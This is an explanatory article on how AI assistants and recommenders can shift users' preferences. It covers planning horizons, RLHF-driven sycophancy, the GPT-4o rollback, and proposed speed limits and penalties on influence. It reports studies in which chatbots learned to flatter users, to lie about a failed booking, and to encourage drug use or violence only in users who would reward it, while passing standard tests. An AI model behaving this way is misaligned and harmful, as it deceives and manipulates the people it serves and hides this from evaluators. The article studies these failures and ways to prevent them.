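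None of the eight objectives penalizes a change for its speed, although constrained real-time reward rules out any departure from the natural course, including a faster one. A reward function in a DR-MDP can give a low score to showing the faked slaughterhouse video, because that is an action, but it can't directly score the move from one outlook to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to score such moves, so that Maya's preferences about *how* she changes would count alongside her preferences about dinner.

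### Why planning less far ahead doesn't solve it

Bob was safe from a system that planned only one or two steps ahead. This suggests that shortening the planning horizon (the number of future steps whose rewards the system considers) could be a simple remedy.

A shorter horizon removes some influence. A system can't learn a ten-step strategy if its training covers only five steps, and it has less time to make up the reward it loses at first by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second point for simple cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step is eventually higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the gains keep adding up while the initial loss stays the same.

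But a system with a short horizon also ignores later harm. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more reward today than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers every later reward. A system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait. One that plans at least two steps ahead at each choice will always choose ordinary news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Yet a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a system to learn to increase its reward by building a compulsive habit. Carroll and colleagues present this as hypothetical and say that whether commercial recommenders find such strategies is still an open question.

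Shortening the horizon also has the perverse effect of removing slow influence, which needs many steps, while leaving influence that works at once. A short-sighted assistant couldn't plan twenty weeks of Sunday conversations with Maya, but it could still learn to use the faked video.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Around 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It picked one video at a time, without an explicit plan. But Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up choosing as if it had planned the whole session. A company that wants a short horizon therefore has to check how much time its measure of success covers, as well as how its software plans.

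### How training produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or please them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It started to reverse the update four days later because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

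The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It later said this was "the wrong call" and that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

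OpenAI had used users' approval both in training the update and in testing it, so the test was badly suited to catching this fault. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is similar to the clickbait problem. OpenAI didn't report whether the update changed what anyone believed or wanted.

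*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a bias in people's ratings becomes a stronger bias in a model. In the paper's idealised version of training, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose Maya writes that beef is no worse for the climate than beans. Before training, the model agrees in 20 percent of its replies and corrects her in the rest. The reward model scores every agreeing reply one point higher than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 40 percent with β at 1, and to 65 percent with β at 2. If the model had initially agreed only once in a thousand replies, it would still agree less than 1 percent of the time with β at 2. Training amplifies a tendency the model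 already has, so a model that reliably gets the facts right before training is harder to corrupt.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimising for human ratings therefore favours agreement often enough to matter, though not always. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic overall after full reinforcement learning than before it.

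Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to the thumbs-up button. As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They haven't yet trained a model with this penalty, and the method depends on software that can reliably recognise agreement.

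The penalty would help with Maya's claim about beans but not with her 30. "I should eat less meat" isn't a factual error, so neither agreeing nor disagreeing with it would count as a mistake. An assistant that learned to please her would probably tell her that her view is sensible whether she was at 30 or at 70. This kind of sycophancy is more like lock-in than like Bob's conversion.

### Learning whom to manipulate

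Flattery is one of the milder things a model can learn from its users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and other AI models played the users. Within a few rounds, it learned a different harmful behaviour in each of four settings:

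- As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these users rated encouragement highly.
- As a booking assistant whose software had failed, it told users that it had made the booking.
- As an adviser to people unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks and made them more likely to try it.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

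The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot's words affected what users did, which affected how they later rated it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic, since the simulated users who took the harmful step then had a good experience. In the therapy and political settings, users already had the desire or opinion that the chatbot learned to support. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that models learn to exploit existing preferences than that they learn to change them.

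In the most worrying result, only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between this chatbot and the original model. A company that checked only average behaviour could miss the few people its product was harming.

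The researchers' attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Talking users out of a trip is harder to detect than lying and comes closer to changing what they want.

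All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and didn't significantly increase harm. Their experiments confirm that a model can learn harmful behavior even over a short horizon, but they can't show whether it would learn to shift someone's values over months.

When the researchers let the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it doesn't prove that the chatbot was sincere or scheming. But an assistant that earns reward from Maya's approval could produce an equally distorted estimate of what she would endorse. If it estimates that she would be at 70 after full reflection, and it gets better ratings from people at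 70, someone should check that estimate with a system whose reward doesn't depend on the answer.

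## Is slower change more legitimate?

The best argument for slow change is that it leaves time to check the assistant's estimate of what someone would endorse. If Maya moves from 30 to 70 in one evening, any check on the 70 comes too late, whereas over twenty weeks of Sunday conversations there is time for a check every week. This argument works only if something during those weeks would expose a mistake. Slow change is also dangerous in its own way, because small steps can lead someone to a view she would have refused at the start.

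### What the extra time is for

Maya doesn't have everything she needs to judge the case against meat on the evening she hears it. On Tuesday she remembers that her doctor once told her she was short of iron. On Thursday she calls her sister, who says that her first month as a vegetarian was miserable but her second was fine. On Saturday she makes a bean stew and finds out whether she would eat it again. The assistant could have raised all of this itself, but then it would have chosen which objections she considered.

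The gap between conversations is what helps her. Limiting an AI to human writing speed, as in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, gives people time to reread a message but not to call a sister.

The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a reason why some changes can't be quick. Her book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. The student can't yet see what is good about the music, so she acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of the value and the expectation of grasping it better. Like Daniel, who came to love jazz by listening closely, she corrects her first impressions as she goes. Maya may have to work in the same way to start caring about pigs or to love cooking vegetables.

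This argument doesn't apply to learning a fact about beef, which takes a minute. It is also more about effort than time. If a planner hides one more meat dish every week, Maya changes slowly, but she isn't aspiring to anything.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests another argument by distinguishing two relations between a person now and the same person later. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as memories, intentions carried out, and desires that persist. It comes in degrees, and it is strong when at least half as many links hold from one day to the next as in an ordinary life. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may have few direct links to herself at 10, but an unbroken chain of days joins them. Someone whose values change completely overnight loses many links at once, while someone who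 changes slowly stays strongly connected to who she was the day before.

Maya's evening leaves almost all of her memories, attachments and plans in place, so it doesn't come close to breaking these links. When a much larger change happens slowly, each stage stays linked to the next, but the slowness doesn't preserve direct links between the first stage and the last. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a large estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. Nobody is manipulating him, but he fears that his ideals will fade slowly as he ages. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to.

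### Do people notice gradual change?

If people are less likely to notice slow change, they have less chance to object to it. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on this. In the first, 76 people saw pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found it more than 10 percent off. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same level. In the six rounds after that, when both groups saw identical estimates, people approved 52 percent of them after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the jump.

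These numbers now deserve no weight. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data.

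*The Slippery Slope* (2015) examines whether people's own misconduct grows in small steps. Big Think quotes figures that appear to come from this research. In the final round of a problem-solving task, 60 percent of people who had faced smaller temptations in earlier rounds cheated to earn $2.50 a problem, compared with about 30 percent of people who had no earlier chance to cheat. But because only the first group had been able to cheat before, practice at cheating could explain the result, rather than the gradual increase in temptation.

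There is better evidence that people's standards can shift unintentionally. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students a thousand dots, one at a time, that ranged from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 percent, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In another study, 84 students judged research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, students rejected ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants didn't prevent it either, but seems to have weakened it.

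In another of the experiments, the researchers reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some of 37 students and all at once for others. The students' idea of blue expanded by about the same amount either way. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the belief that slow change is especially good at shifting people's standards.

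The effect may also depend on what people are judging and whether they get feedback. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not of men's. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that telling people after each answer whether they were right can change the direction of the shift.

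This effect could influence Maya's own rating, because "I should eat less meat" has no fixed standard. As meat becomes rarer in her meals, she may start to count a soup with a little bacon as a meat dish. She could then keep agreeing that she should eat less meat, however little she already eats.

It is still plausible that people miss slow changes more often than fast ones. Gino and Bazerman took the idea partly from earlier vision research, which found that people often fail to see gradual changes. That finding doesn't depend on Gino and Bazerman's data, but nobody has shown that people also miss gradual changes in their own values. And with a written record of her earlier reasons, Maya could see the difference however slowly she changed.

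### Steps that each person approves

Maya could notice every step and still end up somewhere she would have refused to go. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with an imaginary Gandhi, who turns down an offer of $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He then accepts $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. After each pill he gets the same offer again.

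Suppose that his reluctance starts at 100, that each pill removes one point, and that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing five points but no more:

| Who is deciding | How far he is willing to go | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi at 100 | 95 | $5 million |
| Gandhi at 95 | 90 | $10 million |
| Gandhi at 90 | 85 | $15 million |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Gandhi at 5 | 0 | $100 million |

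Gandhi at first planned to stop at 95. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he cares slightly less about pacifism, and 90 doesn't seem so bad to him. After twenty reasonable decisions like this, he has no pacifism left.

Taking only one pill a year would not save Gandhi. He would reach the same point after a century, because the man the earlier pills had produced would still make each decision. Alexander's remedy is to limit the total change. Before he takes any pills, Gandhi can swear to take only five, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the term "Schelling point", which here means an arbitrary point that gains special value as a dividing line. In his everyday example, someone playing a computer game at midnight will always prefer ten more minutes to stopping,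 but may switch the computer off if he sees the choice as stopping at midnight or probably playing all night.

Maya could build a fence too. At 30, she might tell the assistant that she is happy for it to persuade her as far as 45, the low end of where her own reflection might lead, but that it should then drop the subject for a month. Once she reaches 45, she may want to move the fence, as Gandhi does at 95. But she will at least have to decide to move it, perhaps after talking to her sister, instead of drifting past it.

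A fence can also block learning, because learning can follow the same pattern. A teenager who reads only thrillers may agree to try one slightly harder novel, then another, and end up loving books that would have bored her at the start. She would have refused them then, just as Gandhi refuses the murder pill. We can't tell from the series of approved steps whether a person has grown or lost something, so we still have to ask what each step did to their judgement. Gandhi's pills, for example, removed his concern about murder without giving him any reason to abandon it.

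### A more hopeful result about small steps

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied chains like these because they threaten a basic method in economics. Economists usually say that people are better off when they get more of what they want, but that standard shifts if what people want depends on what they have. His *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) and *Freedom, Wealth, and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) examine when a series of apparent improvements can lead back to where it began, which would leave "improvement" with very little meaning.

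In his theory, preferences are *adaptive* if getting used to something never counts against it. For example, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has settled there. An *improving sequence* is a series of options in which the person prefers each option to the last at the time she moves to it.

In the simplest version of the theory, a person consumes two goods and her preferences adjust fully to each combination of goods after one period. Von Weizsäcker proves that if her preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence can return to its starting point, provided that three further assumptions hold:

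- *Continuity.* If she strictly prefers one option to another, a small enough change in the options or in her tastes won't reverse that.
- *Non-satiation.* She always prefers more of every good.
- *Regularity.* Draw a curve through all the combinations she finds exactly as good as a given one. When her tastes change, the new curve through that combination either matches the old one or meets it only at that point.

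The models in the 2013 paper also assume that only her own past consumption changes her preferences.

The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case where we can compare a person's satisfaction before and after her tastes change. Write U(x; q) for her satisfaction with option x when she has tastes q, and let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the tastes she has once she is used to options x₀, x₁ and x₂. Suppose that she enjoys each option most when she is used to it. Then

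U(x₀; q₀) < U(x₁; q₀) ≤ U(x₁; q₁) < U(x₂; q₁) ≤ U(x₂; q₂)

and so on. Her satisfaction rises with every move, because each one is an improvement by her tastes at the time, and it can't fall as she gets used to the new option. It never returns to its first value, so she can't be back at x₀.

The further assumptions are necessary. Von Weizsäcker gives a case with three options, which we can turn into dinners:

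| What Maya is used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | Fish | Beef | Lentils |
| Fish | Lentils | Fish | Beef |
| Lentils | Beef | Lentils | Fish |

These preferences are adaptive, but Maya can go from beef to fish, fish to lentils, and lentils back to beef, and each move is an improvement. Three separate dishes don't satisfy the continuity and non-satiation assumptions, which are about amounts that can vary smoothly. People who like novelty for its own sake can also end up back where they started after a series of improvements. Von Weizsäcker calls their preferences "anti-adaptive", since having something makes them value it less. An app could keep such a person feeling that things were improving without ever making her better off.

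When the theorem applies, it lets us compare two lives that each seem best to the person living them. Someone used to eating beef might refuse to switch straight to lentils, but get there through a series of small steps, approving of each one. If no such series leads back to beef, von Weizsäcker would say that lentils are in a sense better for her.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg raises two objections to von Weizsäcker's argument. The first is that von Weizsäcker assumes people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, which seems right about learning the piano but not about getting used to alcohol or tobacco. The second is that someone who would agree to every step has not agreed to jump straight to the end. An economist who concludes that the end is "truly" better may recommend forcing the person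 to go there at once, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano.

Vanberg's second objection is a better reason than the theorem to prefer the slow route. When Maya agrees to a step, she agrees only to that step, and she can still stop at 50. An assistant can't treat a prediction that she would have agreed to all twenty Sundays as permission to make the whole change in one evening.

The theorem also allows improving sequences that end somewhere terrible, because it only rules out going in circles. Gandhi's slide is an improving sequence, since each version of him prefers the next pill and the money to stopping. It never returns to its start, but it ends with a murderer who has $100 million. The 2005 paper extends the theory to cases where people influence one another's preferences, but an assistant that chooses Maya's steps because they lead to 70 has more control over the sequence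 than a neighbour whose habits she copies.

### Fast changes that seem legitimate

How fast a belief should change depends on the evidence. A juror who is 90 percent sure that a man is guilty should change her mind at once if she sees reliable footage of him in another city at the time of the crime. If she lowered her confidence by only two points a week, she would be too sure of his guilt every week until she finished.

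Values can change fast too. Some parents love their child from the first hour, and we don't usually think they should have waited. A person who visits a slaughterhouse out of curiosity may give up meat that same day. Her decision might not last, but it is hard to see how anyone has wronged her.

When a person's present view does harm, delay allows more of it. Someone who is about to send his savings to a fraudster needs to hear the case against it today. If Maya would be right to eat less meat, waiting harms animals as well as Maya, because farmers meanwhile raise more of them in conditions she would object to.

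To keep Maya to two points a week, the assistant may also have to refuse to answer her questions or give vaguer answers than it could. She would have good reason to complain, so a slow pace is easier to defend for subjects the assistant raises than for questions she asks.

Slow change may appeal to people partly because they like things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this. We can ask people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why its present value is the best. If they can't, we may suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for the current state of affairs.

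Maya would move by half a point a week if only her sister's example influenced her. A critic who says an assistant shouldn't make her change any faster should also say whether even slower change would be better. If it wouldn't, the critic has to explain why her sister happens to have set exactly the right pace. There may be a good explanation, since Bostrom and Ord accept that change can be risky or have other drawbacks in itself. The best candidate is that faster change does more damage before anyone discovers a mistake.

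### A small model of the trade-off

We can make that explanation more precise with a small model. It is our own illustration for this reference, not a published result, and its numbers are guesses. It has five quantities:

- D is the distance from Maya's view to the estimated target, 40 points.
- r is the rate at which the assistant moves her, in points a week.
- p is the chance that the direction is right.
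- L is the number of weeks before anyone notices that the direction is wrong.
- k is the number of weeks that a wrong shift lasts.

The model counts loss in point-weeks. Maya loses one point-week when she spends a week one point away from where she should be. If the direction is right, she needs D/r weeks to reach the target and is on average D/2 points short of it on the way, so the delay costs D²/(2r). If the direction is wrong, she moves r·L points before anyone notices, and the shift lasts k weeks, which costs k·r·L. Weighting each cost by its probability gives

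Expected loss = p·D²/(2r) + (1−p)·k·r·L

Going faster lowers the cost of delay and raises the cost of error. The total is lowest when

r = D·√(p / (2(1−p)kL))

If people take four weeks to notice an error and a wrong shift lasts 26 weeks, the best rate is about 8.3 points a week when the assistant is 90 percent likely to be right, and 3.4 points when it is 60 percent likely to be right. If a wrong shift lasts five years, the best rate for an assistant that is 90 percent likely to be right falls to 2.6 points a week, and it approaches zero as errors become permanent.

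The formula has a flaw at high speeds. It lets a wrong shift grow until someone notices, but an assistant that stops at its target can't move Maya more than 40 points. At anything above 10 points a week, she has moved the full 40 before the four weeks are over, and going faster does no further damage. The table gives the expected loss with that correction:

| Rate | 90 percent likely to be right | 60 percent likely to be right |
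|---|---|---|
| 2 points a week | 381 | 323 |
| 3.4 points a week | 247 | 283 |
| 8.3 points a week | 173 | 403 |
| All 40 points in an evening | 104 | 416 |

If the assistant is 90 percent likely to be right, making the change in one evening is better than any slower rate. A gradual change is best only if the chance of being right is below k/(k + 2L), which is about 76 percent with these numbers. If a wrong shift lasts five years, that threshold rises to 97 percent. In this model, slow change is therefore better when the assistant is unsure or when errors last a long time, and otherwise fast change is better. An overconfident assistant that believed it was 90 percent likely to be right when the true figure was 60 would make the change in one evening and incur an expected loss of 416 instead of 283.

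The most important assumption is that people notice an error after a fixed number of weeks. A blood test for iron can reveal an error this way, and so can a month of dinners that Maya turns out to hate. But if she notices a change only once it has reached 15 points, a wrong shift will reach 15 points at any speed, and a slower pace only delays the benefit of a right one. The case for slowness therefore depends on mistakes coming to light through time and experience, not just through the size of the change. Going slowly helps little if the assistant gives Maya no occasion to check its work.

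The model also uses a single number for the target, although Maya's reflection might end anywhere between 45 and 70. It gives every point equal weight, whether the loss falls on her or on the animals, and it leaves out the pace she would choose for herself.

Most importantly, it leaves out how the assistant changes Maya's preferences. It gives honest conversations and faked videos the same score if they move her at the same rate and are equally likely to be right. Respecting her autonomy may rule out faked videos at any speed. An assistant that uses deception to shift her preferences by two points a week is still deceiving her, and it has to keep doing so for twenty weeks.

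## Can a speed limit on influence be written down and measured?

A speed limit is useful only if developers can state it precisely and check it. They can write it in one line of algebra, although the published version limits how far preferences move instead of how fast. Companies can check the limit for the average of a few thousand users, but the evidence for a single person comes too late to be much use.

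### A cap and a budget

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on systems that shape preferences. One of them, bounded influence, compares a person's preferences under two policies. It uses these symbols:

- π is the policy under test, here that of Maya's assistant.
- π₀ is the baseline policy, which represents how her preferences would have developed otherwise.
- θₜ is her preferences at time t. We can use her rating and count t in weeks.
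- E_π[θₜ] is the average value of θₜ over all the ways things might go under π, and E_π₀[θₜ] is the same average under the baseline.
- d is a measure of distance. For a single rating, it is the number of points between the two averages.

The gap between the two policies at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

and over a period of T weeks the system has to meet two conditions:

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max in every week

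Δ(0) + Δ(1) + ... + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here δ_max is a cap on the gap, and B is a budget for the sum of the gaps. The cap limits how far Maya can move from her baseline, like the fence she might set at 45. It doesn't "limit the speed of change", which is how Kanwal and Tran introduce it. Suppose her baseline stays at 30 and the cap is 10. An assistant that takes her to 40 in the first week and then stops will always pass. One that moves her a single point a week will fail in week 11, when she reaches 41.

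To limit speed, we have to bound the change in the gap from one week to the next. Write g(t) = E_π[θₜ] − E_π₀[θₜ], which is the gap with its sign kept, and require

|g(t) − g(t−1)| ≤ r_max

If r_max is 2 points a week, the jump to 40 exceeds the limit and the change of one point a week stays within it. The sign of Maya's distance from her baseline matters because an assistant could move her from 5 points below it to 5 points above it in a week. She would have moved 10 points, but her distance without the sign would still be 5.

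The repaired rule also needs a limit on how far the assistant can move Maya in total, since two points a week would take her from 30 to 100 in 35 weeks. It also needs an exception for corrections. If a false claim has taken her to 50 and the assistant then admits the mistake, she may drop 20 points in an evening, and the rule should not make the assistant spread its admission over ten weeks.

The budget penalises early movement. Over 40 weeks, jumping to 70 at once uses 40 points each week, or 1,600 in total, while moving one point a week uses 1 + 2 + ... + 40, or 820. A budget of 1,000 would therefore allow the slow route but not the immediate jump. But an assistant that did nothing for 39 weeks and then took Maya to 70 in the last one would use only 40. Because the budget adds up each week's distance from the baseline, it can't stop a late jump, and over a long enough period it rules out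 any lasting change, however gradual.

Both conditions also compare averages, which can hide large shifts. Suppose an assistant tries an argument that is equally likely to move Maya to 50 or, by annoying her, to 10. The average is still 30, so the gap is zero. The same happens if an app moves half its users up 20 points and the other half down 20. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a test environment for AI agents, suggests comparing the whole range of outcomes with and without the agent. That would detect both cases, but it would still miss two groups of users who swapped opinions, because the overall spread of opinion would not change.

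### What to compare her with

These formulas all depend on π₀. Suppose Maya's assistant takes her from 30 to 70 in twenty weeks. The table shows its influence measured against four baselines. As before, her sister's example would have taken her to 40. The figures for random recipes and the teacher are invented.

| Baseline | Maya in week 20 without the assistant | Gap | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
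| Her starting view | 30 | 40 points | 2 points a week |
| Random recipes, most of them with meat | 34 | 36 points | 1.8 points a week |
| No assistant, only her sister's example | 40 | 30 points | 1.5 points a week |
| A human cookery teacher who cares about animals | 60 | 10 points | 0.5 points a week |

With a cap of 15 points, the assistant passes only if we compare it with the teacher. None of these baselines is neutral. Using Maya's starting view rewards the assistant for cancelling out her sister's influence, and random recipes still favour meat. With "no assistant", Maya would probably use some other app, which would influence her too. The teacher is a reasonable standard if Maya wants to learn, but whoever chooses the teacher also chooses the limit, because a more zealous teacher would permit a faster assistant.

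Researchers who try to stop robots from causing side effects face a similar choice. They usually subtract a penalty from the robot's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is the world in which the robot never acted, the robot may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. An assistant with this baseline might answer Maya's questions about beef, earn her approval, and then try to talk her out of what she had learned.

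A designer can avoid this by restarting the baseline at every step, so that it shows what would happen if the system did nothing from then on. For Maya, this means starting each week from her current view. This gives a natural measure of speed, but it omits the continuing effects of what the assistant did earlier. Suppose the assistant gets her to follow ten vegetarian cooks in March, and they move her two points a week until June. By April, the restarted baseline already includes their influence, so the assistant appears to be doing nothing. The penalty therefore has to count delayed effects at the time the assistant causes them, which requires forecasting them.

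Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that a system driving a car on a motorway will crash if it does nothing. Doing nothing isn't always possible either, because a video feed has to show something.

### Penalising the shift in a simulated recommender

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate a recommender system's influence before anyone used it, and then to train the system to have less. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown people and what those people had chosen, so that it could estimate each person's current preferences and predict their next choice. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they let it make a recommendation, used the network to simulate the person's choice, added that choice to the record, and repeated the process.

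They tested this on simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences. The users adapted their tastes to what they expected to see, and were more predictable with some tastes than with others. A recommender could therefore earn more engagement by moving them toward the predictable tastes. The penalised versions also had to choose content that users would have valued with their starting preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows the scores when the researchers trained and tested the recommenders on the simulated users directly:

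| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Looks far ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement by choosing content that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though it may matter more to a company that sells advertising. The penalised recommenders' higher total is also less impressive than it looks, because it adds up the same three scores they were designed to raise.

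In practice, a company would know its users' preferences only through the learned model. Training on the model worked nearly as well, giving a true total of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the model's estimates of the totals for the two far-sighted recommenders in the table were about 6 points apart, when the true difference was nearly 10. The ranking was correct, which is enough to choose the better recommender, but enforcing a cap of 10 points is harder because it requires an accurate estimate of size. The researchers also had to assume how preferences lead to choices, and they deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

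Under a penalty, unlike a cap, the system can still cause a large shift if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. The right size for the penalty is hard to find. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high penalty and lowers it step by step may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that does harm. They also describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the weight of its waste, whatever the waste contains. This penalty can favor a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. A limit on preference change has the same weakness if it counts every point of change equally, since an app would use its allowance on whichever changes earn it the most.

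### Removing the reason to influence

Another approach changes what the system gains from its influence without limiting the size of the effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want from it and easy for a system to do harm by deliberately acting on it. Political beliefs are one example. A system has an incentive to control something delicate if its actions can affect it and this can in turn affect the system's reward. The method excludes effects on reward that come through this path when scoring actions.

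Let a be an action, ā a default action, Z(a) the person's preferences after action a, and U the total reward. Ordinary training chooses a to maximize U(a, Z(a)). Path-specific training chooses a to maximize U(a, Z(ā)), which counts all the other effects of a but scores them as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have after the default.

Suppose Maya rates lamb dinners 7 out of 10 and lentil dinners 4, but after three lentil dinners she would rate them 9. Over ten evenings, lamb earns the planner 70 points and lentils earn 3 × 4 + 7 × 9, or 75. An ordinary planner therefore serves lentils, because changing her taste raises the total. A path-specific planner whose default is that her taste stays the same scores the lentils at 10 × 4, or 40, and serves lamb. If her sister wins her over to lentils anyway, this planner will detect the change and start serving them.

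This does not keep Maya's taste fixed, because the planner has no incentive to counter her sister's influence either. It also has no incentive to help if Maya asks to be taught to like lentils, so the method suits a shopping app better than a tutor.

The method doesn't limit how much a system changes people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in the topics they saw. All three defaults they tried slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers conclude that the method makes a system safe only if its *unintended* effects on people are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political preferences may be stable enough for this, but say the method could fail if the articles a user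 finds most interesting happen to be the ones that radicalise him.

Z(ā) is also a baseline, so the earlier difficulties apply to it too. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the path-specific score without further assumptions, because nobody can observe Maya eating lentils for a week with the taste she would have had if she hadn't eaten them. The developer needs a simulation of her. Even so, this approach would work well with a rate limit. The rate limit would catch a system that moved Maya 40 points by accident, which could happen even without the incentive. Removing the incentive would leave a rate-limited system no reason to look for the most profitable two points a week.

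### Measuring the rate in a large group

The obvious way to measure a system's influence is to keep some people off it. Twitter did this for years with a control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts, which saw posts in reverse chronological order. Huszár et al. (2021) used the group to study which political content the algorithm amplified. Such a holdout group may still see recommendations of some kind. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a test at the retailer Wayfair in which 95 percent of customers saw the usual recommendations and 5 percent saw popular products. People in a holdout group also have friends who use the full system, so some of its influence reaches them anyway.

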